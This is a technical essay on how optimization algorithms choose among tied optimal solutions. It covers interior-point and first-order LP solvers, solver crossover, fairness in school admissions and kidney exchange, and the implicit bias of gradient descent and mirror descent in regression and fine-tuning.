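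Monteiro, Tsuchiya and Wang (1993), in *A simplified global convergence proof of the affine scaling algorithm*, prove that for λ up to 2/3 the iterates converge to a point in the relative interior of the optimal face, meaning an optimal solution with every variable in B positive. The method's estimates of the dual slacks converge to the analytic center of the dual problem's optimal face. So the method centers the dual solution but not the original one. Tsuchiya and Monteiro (1996), in *Superlinear convergence of the affine scaling algorithm*, restate a result that shows why. The products v_j d_j become equal in the limit for the variables in N, as they are on the central path, but the result imposes no such condition on the variables in B, which include the free ones.

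Longer steps can prevent even the centering of the dual, as an example by Hall and Vanderbei shows for λ above 2/3. Tsuchiya and Monteiro explain this threshold using Newton's method on a simplified problem whose only optimum is the origin. There, affine scaling with λ = 1/2 is equivalent to taking full Newton steps toward an analytic center. With λ above 2/3, the equivalent steps are more than twice as long as full Newton steps, so they overshoot by more than the original error and the direction of approach to the origin never settles. For the dual estimates in general problems, they offer this as a plausible explanation, not a proof.

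*Backing PDHG into a Corner* (2025), a paper on a different type of linear programming solver, says that interior-point methods always produce solutions in the center of the optimal face. This is fair for methods that follow the central path closely, but affine scaling is an exception, and the Iri–Imai method is a more extreme one. According to Güler and colleagues, almost all of the Iri–Imai method's continuous trajectories run through the interior but end at vertices.

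### Semidefinite programs

The theorem can also fail outside linear programming. In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a symmetric matrix X, and the condition v ≥ 0 becomes the condition that X has no negative eigenvalues. A linear program is the special case in which X is diagonal. The barrier is μ log det X, and the central path satisfies XS = μI, where S is the matrix of dual slacks and I is the identity matrix. Strict complementarity means that X + S has only positive eigenvalues for some optimal pair. When it holds, the path still ends at the analytic center, according to *On the central path of semidefinite optimization* (2021). But Goldman and Tucker's theorem doesn't extend to semidefinite programs, so strict complementarity may not hold.

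A 1998 paper claimed that the path always ends at the analytic center. Halická, de Klerk and Roos (2002) refuted this in *On the convergence of the central path in semidefinite optimization* with a 4 × 4 example. The example minimizes one diagonal entry, ε, whose smallest possible value is 0. At an optimum, all entries are zero outside a 2 × 2 block with diagonal entries 1 − a and a. With its off-diagonal entries at zero, this block has determinant (1 − a)a, so the analytic center has a = 1/2.

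On the central path, however, X maximizes the determinant of the whole matrix for the current ε, which is

(1 − a)(arε − r³/4 − ε³/4),

where r is another diagonal entry that vanishes at the optimum. For small ε the best r is close to 2√(aε/3). Substituting this value leaves a quantity proportional to (1 − a)a^(3/2), which is largest at a = 3/5. The path therefore ends with 0.4 and 0.6 on the diagonal instead of two halves. The vanishing entries have contributed an extra factor of √a, and it shifts the endpoint much as the slack of the redundant constraint did in the running example.

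Halická and colleagues also prove that the path always converges to an optimal solution. A follow-up paper, *Limiting behavior of the central path in semidefinite optimization*, identifies the endpoint as the analytic center of a certain subset of the optimal set.

Without strict complementarity, the path can also converge much more slowly. Mohammad-Nezhad, Sampourmahani and Terlaky (2026), in *Ramification of Weighted Central Paths and Super-linear Interior-Point Methods for Semi-definite Optimization*, give an example in which the distance to the limit shrinks like √μ. At μ = 10⁻⁸, one entry of the matrix is off by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, while x in the running example is off by 5 × 10⁻⁹. They show that replacing μ with a suitable power of μ makes the path smooth at its endpoint. They use this to build a method that converges quickly even without strict complementarity, under a further regularity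 condition.

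## What solver software returns, and who is affected

Commercial solvers usually return a vertex even when the user chooses an interior-point method, because by default they run crossover after the method approaches the center of the optimal face.

### How crossover works

Crossover first guesses a basis from the interior solution. Some variables outside this basis still lie strictly between their bounds, and crossover pushes them to a bound one at a time while the basic variables adjust to keep the equations satisfied. If a basic variable reaches a bound first, it leaves the basis and the variable being pushed replaces it. *Backing PDHG into a Corner* estimates the number of these pushes as the number of variables off their bounds minus the number of basic variables. At the center of the running example's optimal rectangle, (0.5, 0.5, 5), the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2. If x is basic, pushing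 y to 0 raises x to 1, and pushing z moves it to 0 or 10. Neither push changes the objective, so the objective doesn't affect which corner crossover returns.

Similar pushes remove any nonzero reduced costs from the basic variables, and the simplex method repairs whatever errors remain.

Software developers have several reasons to make crossover the default. A vertex solution is typically more accurate, and Gurobi's *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs MIPs* adds that solvers for integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, start their search from one. The final basis also supports sensitivity analysis, according to FICO, which makes the Xpress solver. If the user later changes the problem, the simplex method can restart from that basis. IBM's CPLEX manual page *barrier crossover algorithm* and the open-source solver HiGHS's guide *Solvers* both describe crossover as the default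 for linear programs after an interior-point method.

Users can turn crossover off. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, setting the Crossover parameter to 0 returns the interior solution, and the solver may run extra iterations to make up for the lower accuracy. In the running example, z would then be near 5, unless the presolver had already fixed it. HiGHS recommends a compromise setting that runs crossover only if the interior-point method stops without establishing optimality. With that setting, whether the user gets a vertex depends on whether the interior-point method established optimality.

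Even Gurobi's default settings do not always give the same vertex. For linear programs, Gurobi runs several algorithms at once and returns the basis of whichever finishes first. Gurobi's *Parameter Guidelines* warn that in rare cases a different algorithm finishes first on a second run, which can produce a different optimal solution. Selecting a single algorithm avoids this.

### What first-order solvers return

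A newer family of solvers needs only multiplications by the constraint matrix, which graphics processors do quickly. Most of them build on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which Gurobi added in version 13.0 in November 2025. PDHG is often faster than the simplex and interior-point methods but typically much less accurate, according to *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (Rothberg, 2026).

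PDHG updates the variables v and the prices p of the constraints in turn. For the problem of maximizing c·v subject to Av = b and v ≥ 0, one iteration is

v_new = v + τ(c − Aᵀp), with negative entries replaced by 0,

p_new = p + σ(A(2v_new − v) − b),

where τ and σ are step sizes. Each variable rises if its contribution to the objective exceeds the cost of the resources it uses at current prices, and each price rises if the variables use more of a resource than there is. For an inequality such as x + y ≤ 1, the solver also keeps the price from falling below 0.

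In the running example, z is not in the objective or in any constraint except its bounds, so PDHG never moves it from 2. PDHG updates x and y identically, so they stay 0.2 apart unless one of them hits zero. With both step sizes at 1/4 and a starting price of 0, neither hits zero, and the method ends at (0.4, 0.6, 2). With a starting price of 2, both fall to 0 within two steps, which erases the difference, and the method ends at (0.5, 0.5, 2). The result therefore depends on the initial price as well as the initial variables.

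The Halpern variant adds a pull toward an anchor, usually the starting point. Lu and Yang (2024), in *Restarted Halpern PDHG for Linear Programming*, write it as

u_(k+1) = (k + 1)/(k + 2) · T(u_k) + 1/(k + 2) · u_0,

where u combines the variables and prices, T is one PDHG iteration and u_0 is the anchor. The weight on the anchor shrinks to zero, but slowly enough to determine the limit. As *HPPP* (2024) explains, the iterates converge to the solution nearest the anchor, in a distance that involves both variables and prices. For a linear program with equation constraints, this distance picks the same variables as ordinary distance does. The only term that mixes variables with prices depends on the variables through Av, which equals b at every optimum. In the running example, the limit is (0.4, 0.6, 2) whether the price starts at 0 or 2.

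Practical solvers weaken this guarantee. Lu and Yang's algorithm and a more recent solver, *H-PDLP* (2026), restart from time to time and move the anchor to a point near the current one. After a restart, the pull is toward the new anchor.

| Method in the running example (step sizes 1/4) | Starting price 0 | Starting price 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PDHG | (0.4, 0.6, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 2) |
| Halpern PDHG, no restart | (0.4, 0.6, 2) | (0.4, 0.6, 2) |
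| Halpern PDHG, one restart after the first step | (0.4, 0.6, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 2) |

The schedule of weights also affects which solution the method reaches. *Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters* (2025) gives an example in which the anchor weights shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the method converges to a solution other than the nearest one. Adding a logarithmic barrier changes the selection rule entirely. The fixed points of the method in *A Barrier Primal Dual Hybrid Gradient Method for Solving Linear Programming Problems* (2026) are the solutions of the barrier problem, so z would go to 5.

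HiGHS returns the first-order solution unchanged because it has no crossover for such solutions. Xpress leaves crossover off by default after the first-order method. Gurobi runs crossover, which moves z to a bound.

Loose tolerances also create ties between solutions whose objective values differ slightly. *Backing PDHG into a Corner* gives 10⁻⁴ as the most common relative tolerance in tests of these methods. If the running example's objective included an extra 0.00001z, the only optimal value of z would be 10, but a solution with z = 2 would still meet this tolerance.

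The same paper tested PDHG on 63 problems with large optimal faces. PDHG ran about twice as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method on these problems, but the two were about equally fast on a set of generally hard problems. The paper's tentative explanation is that PDHG can stop anywhere on the face, while the interior-point method has to find the center. The paper also tried to speed up crossover by giving PDHG a random second objective that drives it toward a corner. On the 54 problems that finished within an hour, this cut crossover time by 88 percent on average. But the extra phase took about four times as many iterations as the original solve, and only about a fifth of the problems finished sooner overall.

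### The twins example

When the variables stand for people, the software's choice among optimal solutions decides who gets something. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, illustrate this with a school that has three places left and five applicants. Two of them are twins who will only enroll together. The problem is

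maximize 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

subject to 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 3, with each variable 0 or 1,

where x₁ stands for the twins and the other variables for one student each. Four solutions fill all three places. Three of them admit the twins and one other student, and the fourth admits the three single students.

Demeulemeester and colleagues ran this problem on Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9 with default settings. Both returned the solution that admits the three single students, whatever order the variables were in. The twins never got in, although three of the four optimal solutions include them. Other versions may return a different solution, but the school would have no more reason to accept it.

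A lottery over the optimal solutions can give everyone the same chance of admission. To do so, it must choose the three single students with probability 40 percent and each of the three solutions that include the twins with probability 20 percent. The twins' chance is then 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 percent, and each single student's is 40 + 20 = 60 percent. This is the highest equal chance possible with three places for five people. Drawing the four solutions with equal probability would instead give the twins a 75 percent chance and each single student 50 percent.

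Equal chances are not always possible. In another example from the paper, the optimal solutions are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Person 2 is selected exactly when person 3 or 4 is, so person 2's chance is the sum of theirs.

### Kidney exchange

The same problem arises in kidney exchange. Many patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. Exchange programs group these patient-donor pairs into cycles, usually of two or three pairs, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Some programs also use chains that begin with a donor who has no particular recipient. The software typically maximizes the number of transplants, and many different sets of patients can reach that maximum. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that the decision about whom to include is "left up to the whims of solvers".

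Chang and colleagues measured how uneven those decisions are. They drew 25 test pools, each with 200 patient-donor pairs and 10 donors without a recipient, from historical data of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a US program. They compared a solver run as usual, the same solver with the variables and constraints randomly shuffled, and a leximin lottery, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

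With the usual solver, some pairs were almost certain to be left out even though other optimal solutions included them. The leximin lottery gave these pairs about a 1-in-5 chance of being selected. Shuffling the variables and constraints came close to the lottery, though the lottery moved a further 2.7 percent of the total selection probability toward the pairs least likely to be chosen. Shuffling the names of the pairs before building the integer program is easier and worked almost as well as shuffling the variables and constraints.

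The researchers then simulated a pool that a new batch of pairs joined every 30 days, using exchanges between two pairs and weights based on US policy. Average waiting times among matched pairs, in 30-day periods, were:

| Method | Pairs matched | Mean wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Shuffled order | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Leximin lottery | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |

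Shuffling shortened the 90th-percentile wait by about 20 days without reducing the number of transplants. One likely reason is that it gives unmatched pairs a new random position each month, so the same pairs don't keep losing ties. But the simulation is simple, and its waiting times exclude pairs that were never matched.

Demeulemeester and colleagues reported less favorable results for shuffling. They randomly reordered the variables in kidney exchange problems with up to 70 pairs. In almost all of the largest problems, the unluckiest pair's chance was below 5 percent of what the best lottery could give it. The two studies used different data and integer programs, and measured different things. Shuffling can spread chances well across most of a pool and shorten the average wait while leaving a few pairs with almost no chance, so protecting every pair requires an explicit lottery.

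### Second objectives, lotteries and ranges

A user who knows how to rank the tied solutions can give the solver a second objective. The solver finds the best value of the original objective, adds a constraint that preserves it, and then optimizes the second one. In the running example, minimizing z second gives z = 0, but x and y remain tied. Chang and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they restricted the choice to maximum exchanges with the fewest three-pair cycles, which are harder to organize because all the operations must happen at once. The restriction barely changed the leximin lottery's chances, so many ties must have remained.

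Fairness rules can also be constraints on the original problem. In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) require similar selection rates for groups such as men and women among patients who are equally hard to match. Unlike a second objective that only breaks ties, such a rule can reduce the number of transplants, though the loss may be small. Chang and colleagues prove that a program limited to cycles of two or three can include any pair that belongs to such a cycle by giving up at most three other places. In about half of their test pools, giving up at most one place was enough to give every such pair some chance of being selected.

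Lotteries suit cases where the tied solutions differ only in whom they favor. A program can run one without listing every optimal solution. It can start with a few, compute the best probabilities for them, use the solver to find another optimal solution that would make the lottery fairer, and repeat. Another rule needs even less computation. It puts the people in random order and lets each in turn discard the remaining optimal solutions that exclude them, unless that would leave no solutions. In the twins example, this rule gives the twins a 50 percent chance and each single student about 67 percent. On kidney exchange problems, Demeulemeester and colleagues found that the pair with the lowest chance under this rule always got at least 40 percent of the highest minimum chance any lottery could achieve.

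A lottery among optimal solutions can be unfair if some of them have been excluded. To save time, modelers often add constraints that discard some optimal solutions, and these may be the only ones that include a particular person.

Range analysis shows how much each variable can vary among the optimal solutions, without choosing one of them. The user fixes the objective at its best value and then minimizes and maximizes each variable in turn. In the running example, x and y can each range from 0 to 1, and z from 0 to 10. When the variables are yes-or-no choices about people, at most one additional solve per person shows whether that person is in all, some or none of the optimal solutions. In Demeulemeester and colleagues' problems with 70 pairs, this took about a second and showed that an average of 29.5 pairs were in some optimal solutions but not others.

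Biologists call the same technique flux variability analysis. They model a cell's metabolism as a linear program whose variables are the rates of its chemical reactions, often with growth as the objective. Many combinations of rates give the same growth, so they compute the lowest and highest rate each reaction can have at that growth. These separate ranges do not show how the variables depend on one another. In the running example, x and y can each be 1, but not both at once.

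## Why gradient descent on least squares stops near its starting point

On a least-squares problem, plain gradient descent goes to the optimal solution nearest its starting point because it never moves in a direction that leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged. In the running example, it ends at (0.4, 0.6, 2), with z still at its starting value.

### Every step is a combination of the training examples

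Linear regression predicts a target number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let each row of a matrix X hold the inputs of one training example, let Y be the list of targets, and let w be the list of weights. The predictions are Xw, and least squares minimizes

L(w) = ½‖Xw − Y‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared errors. Suppose there are more weights than examples and no example is a combination of the others. Then infinitely many choices of w fit the data exactly, with Xw = Y.

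The gradient of this loss is Xᵀ(Xw − Y), a weighted sum of the rows of X, with each row weighted by the current error on that example. Every step therefore lies in the span of the data, the set of all weighted sums of the examples.

Now take any direction v orthogonal to the span, so that Xv = 0. Moving along v changes no prediction on the training data, and the gradient has no component along it:

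v · Xᵀ(Xw − Y) = (Xv) · (Xw − Y) = 0.

Gradient descent therefore never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to the span. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that the starting point alone determines this component, because the data contain no information about it.

### The limit is the nearest solution

After any number of steps from a starting point w₀, the weights have the form w₀ + Xᵀa, where a contains one number per example. If they fit the data exactly, then

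Xw₀ + XXᵀa = Y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹(Y − Xw₀).

The inverse exists because the examples are independent. Only one exact fit is therefore within reach of the method:

w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(Y − Xw₀), with X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The pseudoinverse X⁺ of X converts the initial errors, Y − Xw₀, into a change in the weights that removes those errors.

No other solution is as close to w₀. If u is another exact fit, then Xu = Xw∞, so u − w∞ is orthogonal to the span, while w∞ − w₀ lies in it. By the Pythagorean theorem,

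‖u − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖u − w∞‖²,

which is larger than ‖w∞ − w₀‖² unless u = w∞.

With w₀ = 0, gradient descent converges to X⁺Y, the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest Euclidean length. In Zhao's two-parameter problem, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, this solution is (0.2, 0.4). Starting from (1, 1) instead gives (0.6, 0.2). *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that researchers call the rule a "minimum-norm" bias only because they usually start at zero. The name is misleading for fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights.

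If the examples contradict one another, no exact fit exists. Batra (2025) notes in *Gradient Flow Implicitly Regularizes to the Minimum-Norm Solution in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that gradient descent then converges to a minimizer of the squared error. The formula for w∞ still holds with the general definition of the pseudoinverse, and the limit is still the minimizer nearest the starting point.

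### The running example and the step size

In least-squares form, the running example has the loss ½(x + y − 1)². This amounts to one training example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and target 1. The gradient is (x + y − 1) · (1, 1, 0), so x and y always move by equal amounts and z doesn't move. Here XXᵀ = 2 and X⁺ = (1/2, 1/2, 0). The initial prediction is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low, so the limit is

(0.1, 0.3, 2) + 0.6 · (1/2, 1/2, 0) = (0.4, 0.6, 2).

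This form drops the original bounds, but the limit still satisfies them from any feasible start. This limit is also the point that the Halpern variant of PDHG reaches without restarts. The difference between x and y stays at 0.2, but their ratio, which primal-dual affine scaling preserved, changes from 1:3 to 2:3.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2η, where η is the step size:

| Step size | After one step | After two steps | Limit |
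|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (0.25, 0.45, 2) | (0.325, 0.525, 2) | (0.4, 0.6, 2) |
| 1/2 | (0.4, 0.6, 2) | (0.4, 0.6, 2) | (0.4, 0.6, 2) |
| 3/4 | (0.55, 0.75, 2) | (0.325, 0.525, 2) | (0.4, 0.6, 2) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.9, 2) | (0.1, 0.3, 2) | none |

With a step size of 1, the method jumps back and forth forever, and with a larger one the error grows, but z stays at 2 in both cases. In general, the error splits into components, and each step multiplies each component by its own factor 1 − ηs², where η is the step size and the values s² are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. A constant step size guarantees convergence if it is positive and below 2 divided by the largest s². Within that range, the step size affects the speed and path of convergence but not the limit.

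Gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged only in directions that don't affect the prediction for any training example. A weight with a small effect still moves a little. If the training example had inputs (1, 1, 0.1), z would rise from 2 to about 2.02, while x and y would each rise by about 0.2.

### Mini-batches, momentum and early stopping

In practice, developers compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, give a short proof that the limit is the same even with one example per step. Let e be the error on example i, whose inputs are the row Xᵢ. For every exact solution u, the step reduces the squared distance from the weights to u by

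η(2 − η‖Xᵢ‖²)e².

This amount doesn't depend on u, so the squared distance to every solution falls by the same amount, and the solutions stay in the same order by distance. The method ends at distance zero from the solution it converges to, so that solution must have been the nearest one at the start. In the running example, the squared distance falls from 0.18 to 0 for (0.4, 0.6, 2) and from 9.20 to 9.02 for the analytic center, (0.5, 0.5, 5).

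The proof requires a step size below 2/‖Xᵢ‖² for every example and data that the model can fit exactly. Without an exact fit, some example always has an error, so updates with a constant step size keep moving the weights.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous movement to each step. All previous movements lie in the span of the data, so their sum does too. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues state this result for a start at zero in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). It extends to any starting point w₀, because measuring the weights relative to w₀ puts the start at zero.

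Early stopping ends training before the error reaches zero. Rosasco, in *Implicit Regularization*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives how far each component has moved by then. After t steps, it has covered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

of the way to its final value. Suppose that η = 1/2 and that one component has s² = 1 and another has s² = 0.01. After ten steps, the first has covered 99.9 percent of the way and the second only about 5 percent. Early stopping therefore leaves the weights close to their initial values in directions that the examples barely touch, as well as in those they don't touch at all. The stopped model isn't optimal, but no other weights that make the same training predictions are closer to the start.

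Rosasco compares this with adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which moves each component a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the way, where λ is the strength of the penalty, suitably scaled. Rosasco dates the convergence result to the 1950s and the stabilizing effect of stopping early to the 1980s or earlier.

The choice of loss matters more. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the result for squared loss also holds for any loss with its minimum at a single finite prediction. The losses used for classification, including the one that language models train on, can instead keep falling as the model becomes more confident. Liang and Shi (2022), in *Implicit Regularization I*, consider such a loss on two classes that a linear model can separate perfectly. From every starting point, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the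 widest margin. The orthogonal component still never changes, but it becomes negligible as the rest grows.

### Wide networks that behave like linear models

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters θ, but close to the starting point θ₀ it is approximately

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is a linear model that uses the gradient of the output on each example in place of the inputs. Training this linearized network on squared error therefore leads to the exact fit nearest θ₀.

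Between 2018 and 2020, theorists proved that very wide networks stay close to this approximation throughout training. With so many parameters, each needs to change only slightly to correct the errors, so the gradients hardly change either. Jin and Montúfar (2020) review these results in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. One is the discovery by Chizat and colleagues of "lazy training", in which a model reaches zero loss while its parameters hardly change. The gap between a network's outputs and those of its linearization shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so a network 100 times as wide has a gap about a tenth the size.

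Jin and Montúfar also worked out what this means for the function computed by a network with one input and one hidden layer. Apart from a linear adjustment to the data, training keeps the network's initial function and adds the smoothest curve that corrects its errors. For some common ways of drawing the initial weights, this curve is a cubic spline.

### Why "near the start" is weaker than "nearest to the start"

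*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves a weaker guarantee for nonlinear networks. It assumes that the matrix of output gradients changes little near the starting point and that its singular values there lie between α and β. Gradient descent then reaches an exact fit whose distance from the starting point is at most 4β/α times that of the nearest exact fit. With smaller steps, the factor falls to β/α.

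Such a bound limits how far the parameters move but not in which direction. In the running example, the nearest solution is about 0.42 from the start. A guarantee with a factor of 4 would allow any optimal solution within about 1.70 of the start, including those with x = 0.4, y = 0.6 and z anywhere from about 0.36 to 3.64. The distance bound therefore allows z to change even though changing it does not lower the loss, whereas the projection argument fixes z at exactly 2.

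Oymak and Soltanolkotabi recovered the exact result for one nonlinear family, models that pass a weighted sum through a strictly increasing function. The gradients of these models still lie in the span of the data. For networks with a hidden layer, their theorem requires at least as many inputs per example as there are training examples. Networks used in practice fit their data with far less, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge a "huge gap" between their result and practice.

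### What later work found

These theorems now describe a limiting case more than ordinary training. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that networks often operate far from the linearized regime, with internal representations that adapt to the task. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified version of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. They calculated that matching the network's linear limit on a standard set of handwritten digits would require a width above 10²⁴, at least 12 orders of magnitude beyond the largest known architectures.

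Those results concern training from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and usually changes it less, so the linear approximation is more likely to hold. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the wide-network theorems to pretrained starting points, but only for sufficiently wide networks.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. It tracked the tangent kernel, a table of the dot products between the gradients for different examples, which stays constant in a linear model. The kernel's overall size changed, so training was not exactly linear, but its cosine similarity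 to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplified directions already present at the start. However, the largest entries dominate cosine similarity, so weaker directions could have changed without lowering it much.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured distances directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentiment, they found:

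| Penalty λ | Distance from start | Gap to linearized model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation. On this task, only the stronger penalties did so, and the weaker ones widened the gap. Without a penalty, the parameters moved more than three times as far as they did with λ = 0.5, and accuracy was no better. Ordinary fine-tuning did not reach solutions that were much closer to the start and about as good, so a developer can't assume that it stops at the nearest good solution. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment used the optimizer AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, and equal accuracy doesn't mean equal training loss.

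The pretrained weights can also change the selection rule. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes diagonal linear networks, simple models that compute a linear function but encode each weight as a product of parameters. Fine-tuning shifts between favoring solutions of small Euclidean length and favoring sparse ones, in which most weights are zero, depending on the overall and relative scales of the pretrained parameters.

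## How the optimizer and the parameterization change the choice

Plain gradient descent stops at the optimum nearest its starting point because it measures each step by Euclidean length. A method that measures steps differently can stop elsewhere in the same optimal set. Changing how the weights are parameterized can also change which optimum plain gradient descent reaches.

### Mirror descent and Bregman divergence

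Mirror descent lets the user choose the measure of distance. The user picks a strictly convex function φ, called the potential, and the method uses its Bregman divergence:

D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v) · (u − v).

This is the gap at u between φ and its tangent at v. It is zero only when u = v, and D(u, v) usually differs from D(v, u). Each step minimizes a linear approximation of the loss plus 1/η times the divergence from the current point, which gives

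∇φ(v_new) = ∇φ(v_old) − η ∇L(v_old).

If φ is half the squared length, the divergence is half the squared distance and the method is ordinary gradient descent.

On least squares, ∇L always lies in the span of the data, so ∇φ(v) can move only within that span. Suppose the method converges to an exact fit v∞ from a start v₀, and let u be any other exact fit. Then

D(u, v₀) = D(u, v∞) + D(v∞, v₀).

The definition also produces the term (∇φ(v∞) − ∇φ(v₀)) · (u − v∞), which is zero because the first factor lies in the span and the second is orthogonal to it. So no exact fit is closer to the start than v∞ in this divergence. Zhao reaches the same conclusion from the optimality conditions.

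For positive variables, a common choice is the entropy potential, Σ (v log v − v). Its divergence is Σ [u log(u/v) − u + v], which equals the KL divergence when u and v are probability distributions. Each step multiplies a variable by exp(−η times the loss's derivative with respect to that variable). In the running example, the loss ½(x + y − 1)² has the same derivative with respect to x and y, so each step multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at 1 to 3. Since z stays at 2, the method ends at (0.25, 0.75, 2). Gradient descent instead preserves the difference between x and y, so it ends at (0.4, 0.6, 2).

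| Solution | Entropy divergence from start | Squared Euclidean distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75, 2) | 0.316 | 0.225 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 2) | 0.370 | 0.180 |

As a policy, the entropy solution is the starting model with the bad response removed and the other probabilities scaled up so that they sum to one. Natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, changes probabilities in a similar multiplicative way.

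In both solutions z stays at 2 because the potential is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable. A potential that links variables can move z. For example, a quadratic potential with a suitable cross term makes z rise by half as much as x at every step, so the method ends at (0.4, 0.6, 2.15).

The choice of potential can also affect how well a trained network performs. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes earlier experiments that used mirror descent to train ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. A potential based on the sum of absolute values gave a sparse network that did worse than one trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A potential based on the tenth powers of the weights, which heavily penalizes large individual weights, did best. The ranking differed in other experiments with other models and datasets.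 For linear regression, Varma and Hassibi show that the best potential depends on the distribution of the true weights, which the learner usually doesn't know.

### Encoding weights as products

Changing how a program encodes the weights can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Suppose it stores each weight w as u², and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w. Gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate −2ug, so w changes at the rate

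2u · (−2ug) = −4wg.

Mirror descent with the entropy potential changes w at the rate −wg. Zhao points out that the two methods follow the same path, one four times as fast as the other. A weight near zero hardly changes under either method.

Squares can't represent negative weights, so researchers often study the encoding w = u² − v², a simple diagonal linear network. If every u and v starts at α, every weight starts at zero. With a single training example whose inputs are aᵢ, very small steps lead to

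wᵢ = 2α² sinh(s·aᵢ),

where s is the same for all weights and takes whatever value fits the example. If α is large, a small s is enough. The function sinh is almost linear near zero, so the weights are nearly proportional to the inputs, as in the solution of smallest Euclidean length. If α is small, s must be large. There sinh grows exponentially, and the weight with the largest input does almost all the work.

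In Zhao's two-parameter problem, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, the results are:

| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.421 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

The first row is close to (0.2, 0.4), the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, and the last is close to (0, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. All four runs start with both weights at zero, so their initial predictions are the same. Knowing what a model does at the start of fine-tuning is therefore not enough to predict which solution training will reach.

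Not every encoding corresponds to a simple norm. If a program stores a matrix as the product YYᵀ, gradient descent from a small start tends to find low-rank matrices. Researchers conjectured that gradient descent minimizes the sum of the singular values, the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute values. Zhao reports that the conjecture fails in general and that training sometimes finds a matrix of even lower rank.

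An optimizer can also reproduce the effect of an encoding. Pascanu and colleagues discuss Power-propagation, which raises each stored parameter to a power so that small weights move slowly and many stay near zero. They point out that multiplying each gradient by a power of the weight's size has the same effect without changing the model. The encoding is much less effective with the standard optimizer Adam, which rescales the gradients and so undoes much of the slowing.

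### When the start stops mattering

The results so far depend on the starting point because least squares has finite solutions. When a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, the weights instead grow without limit, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin separator from any starting point. We can see why from the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is common in classification. Here m is the model's score times the example's label (+1 or −1), so m is positive when the classification is correct.

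Once the scores are large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest m come to outweigh all the others. The weights become, up to scale, a combination of these hardest examples, and this combination gives the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest m as large as possible for weights of a given length. Zhao gives the growth rate as log t, where t is training time, plus a smaller term of order log log t.

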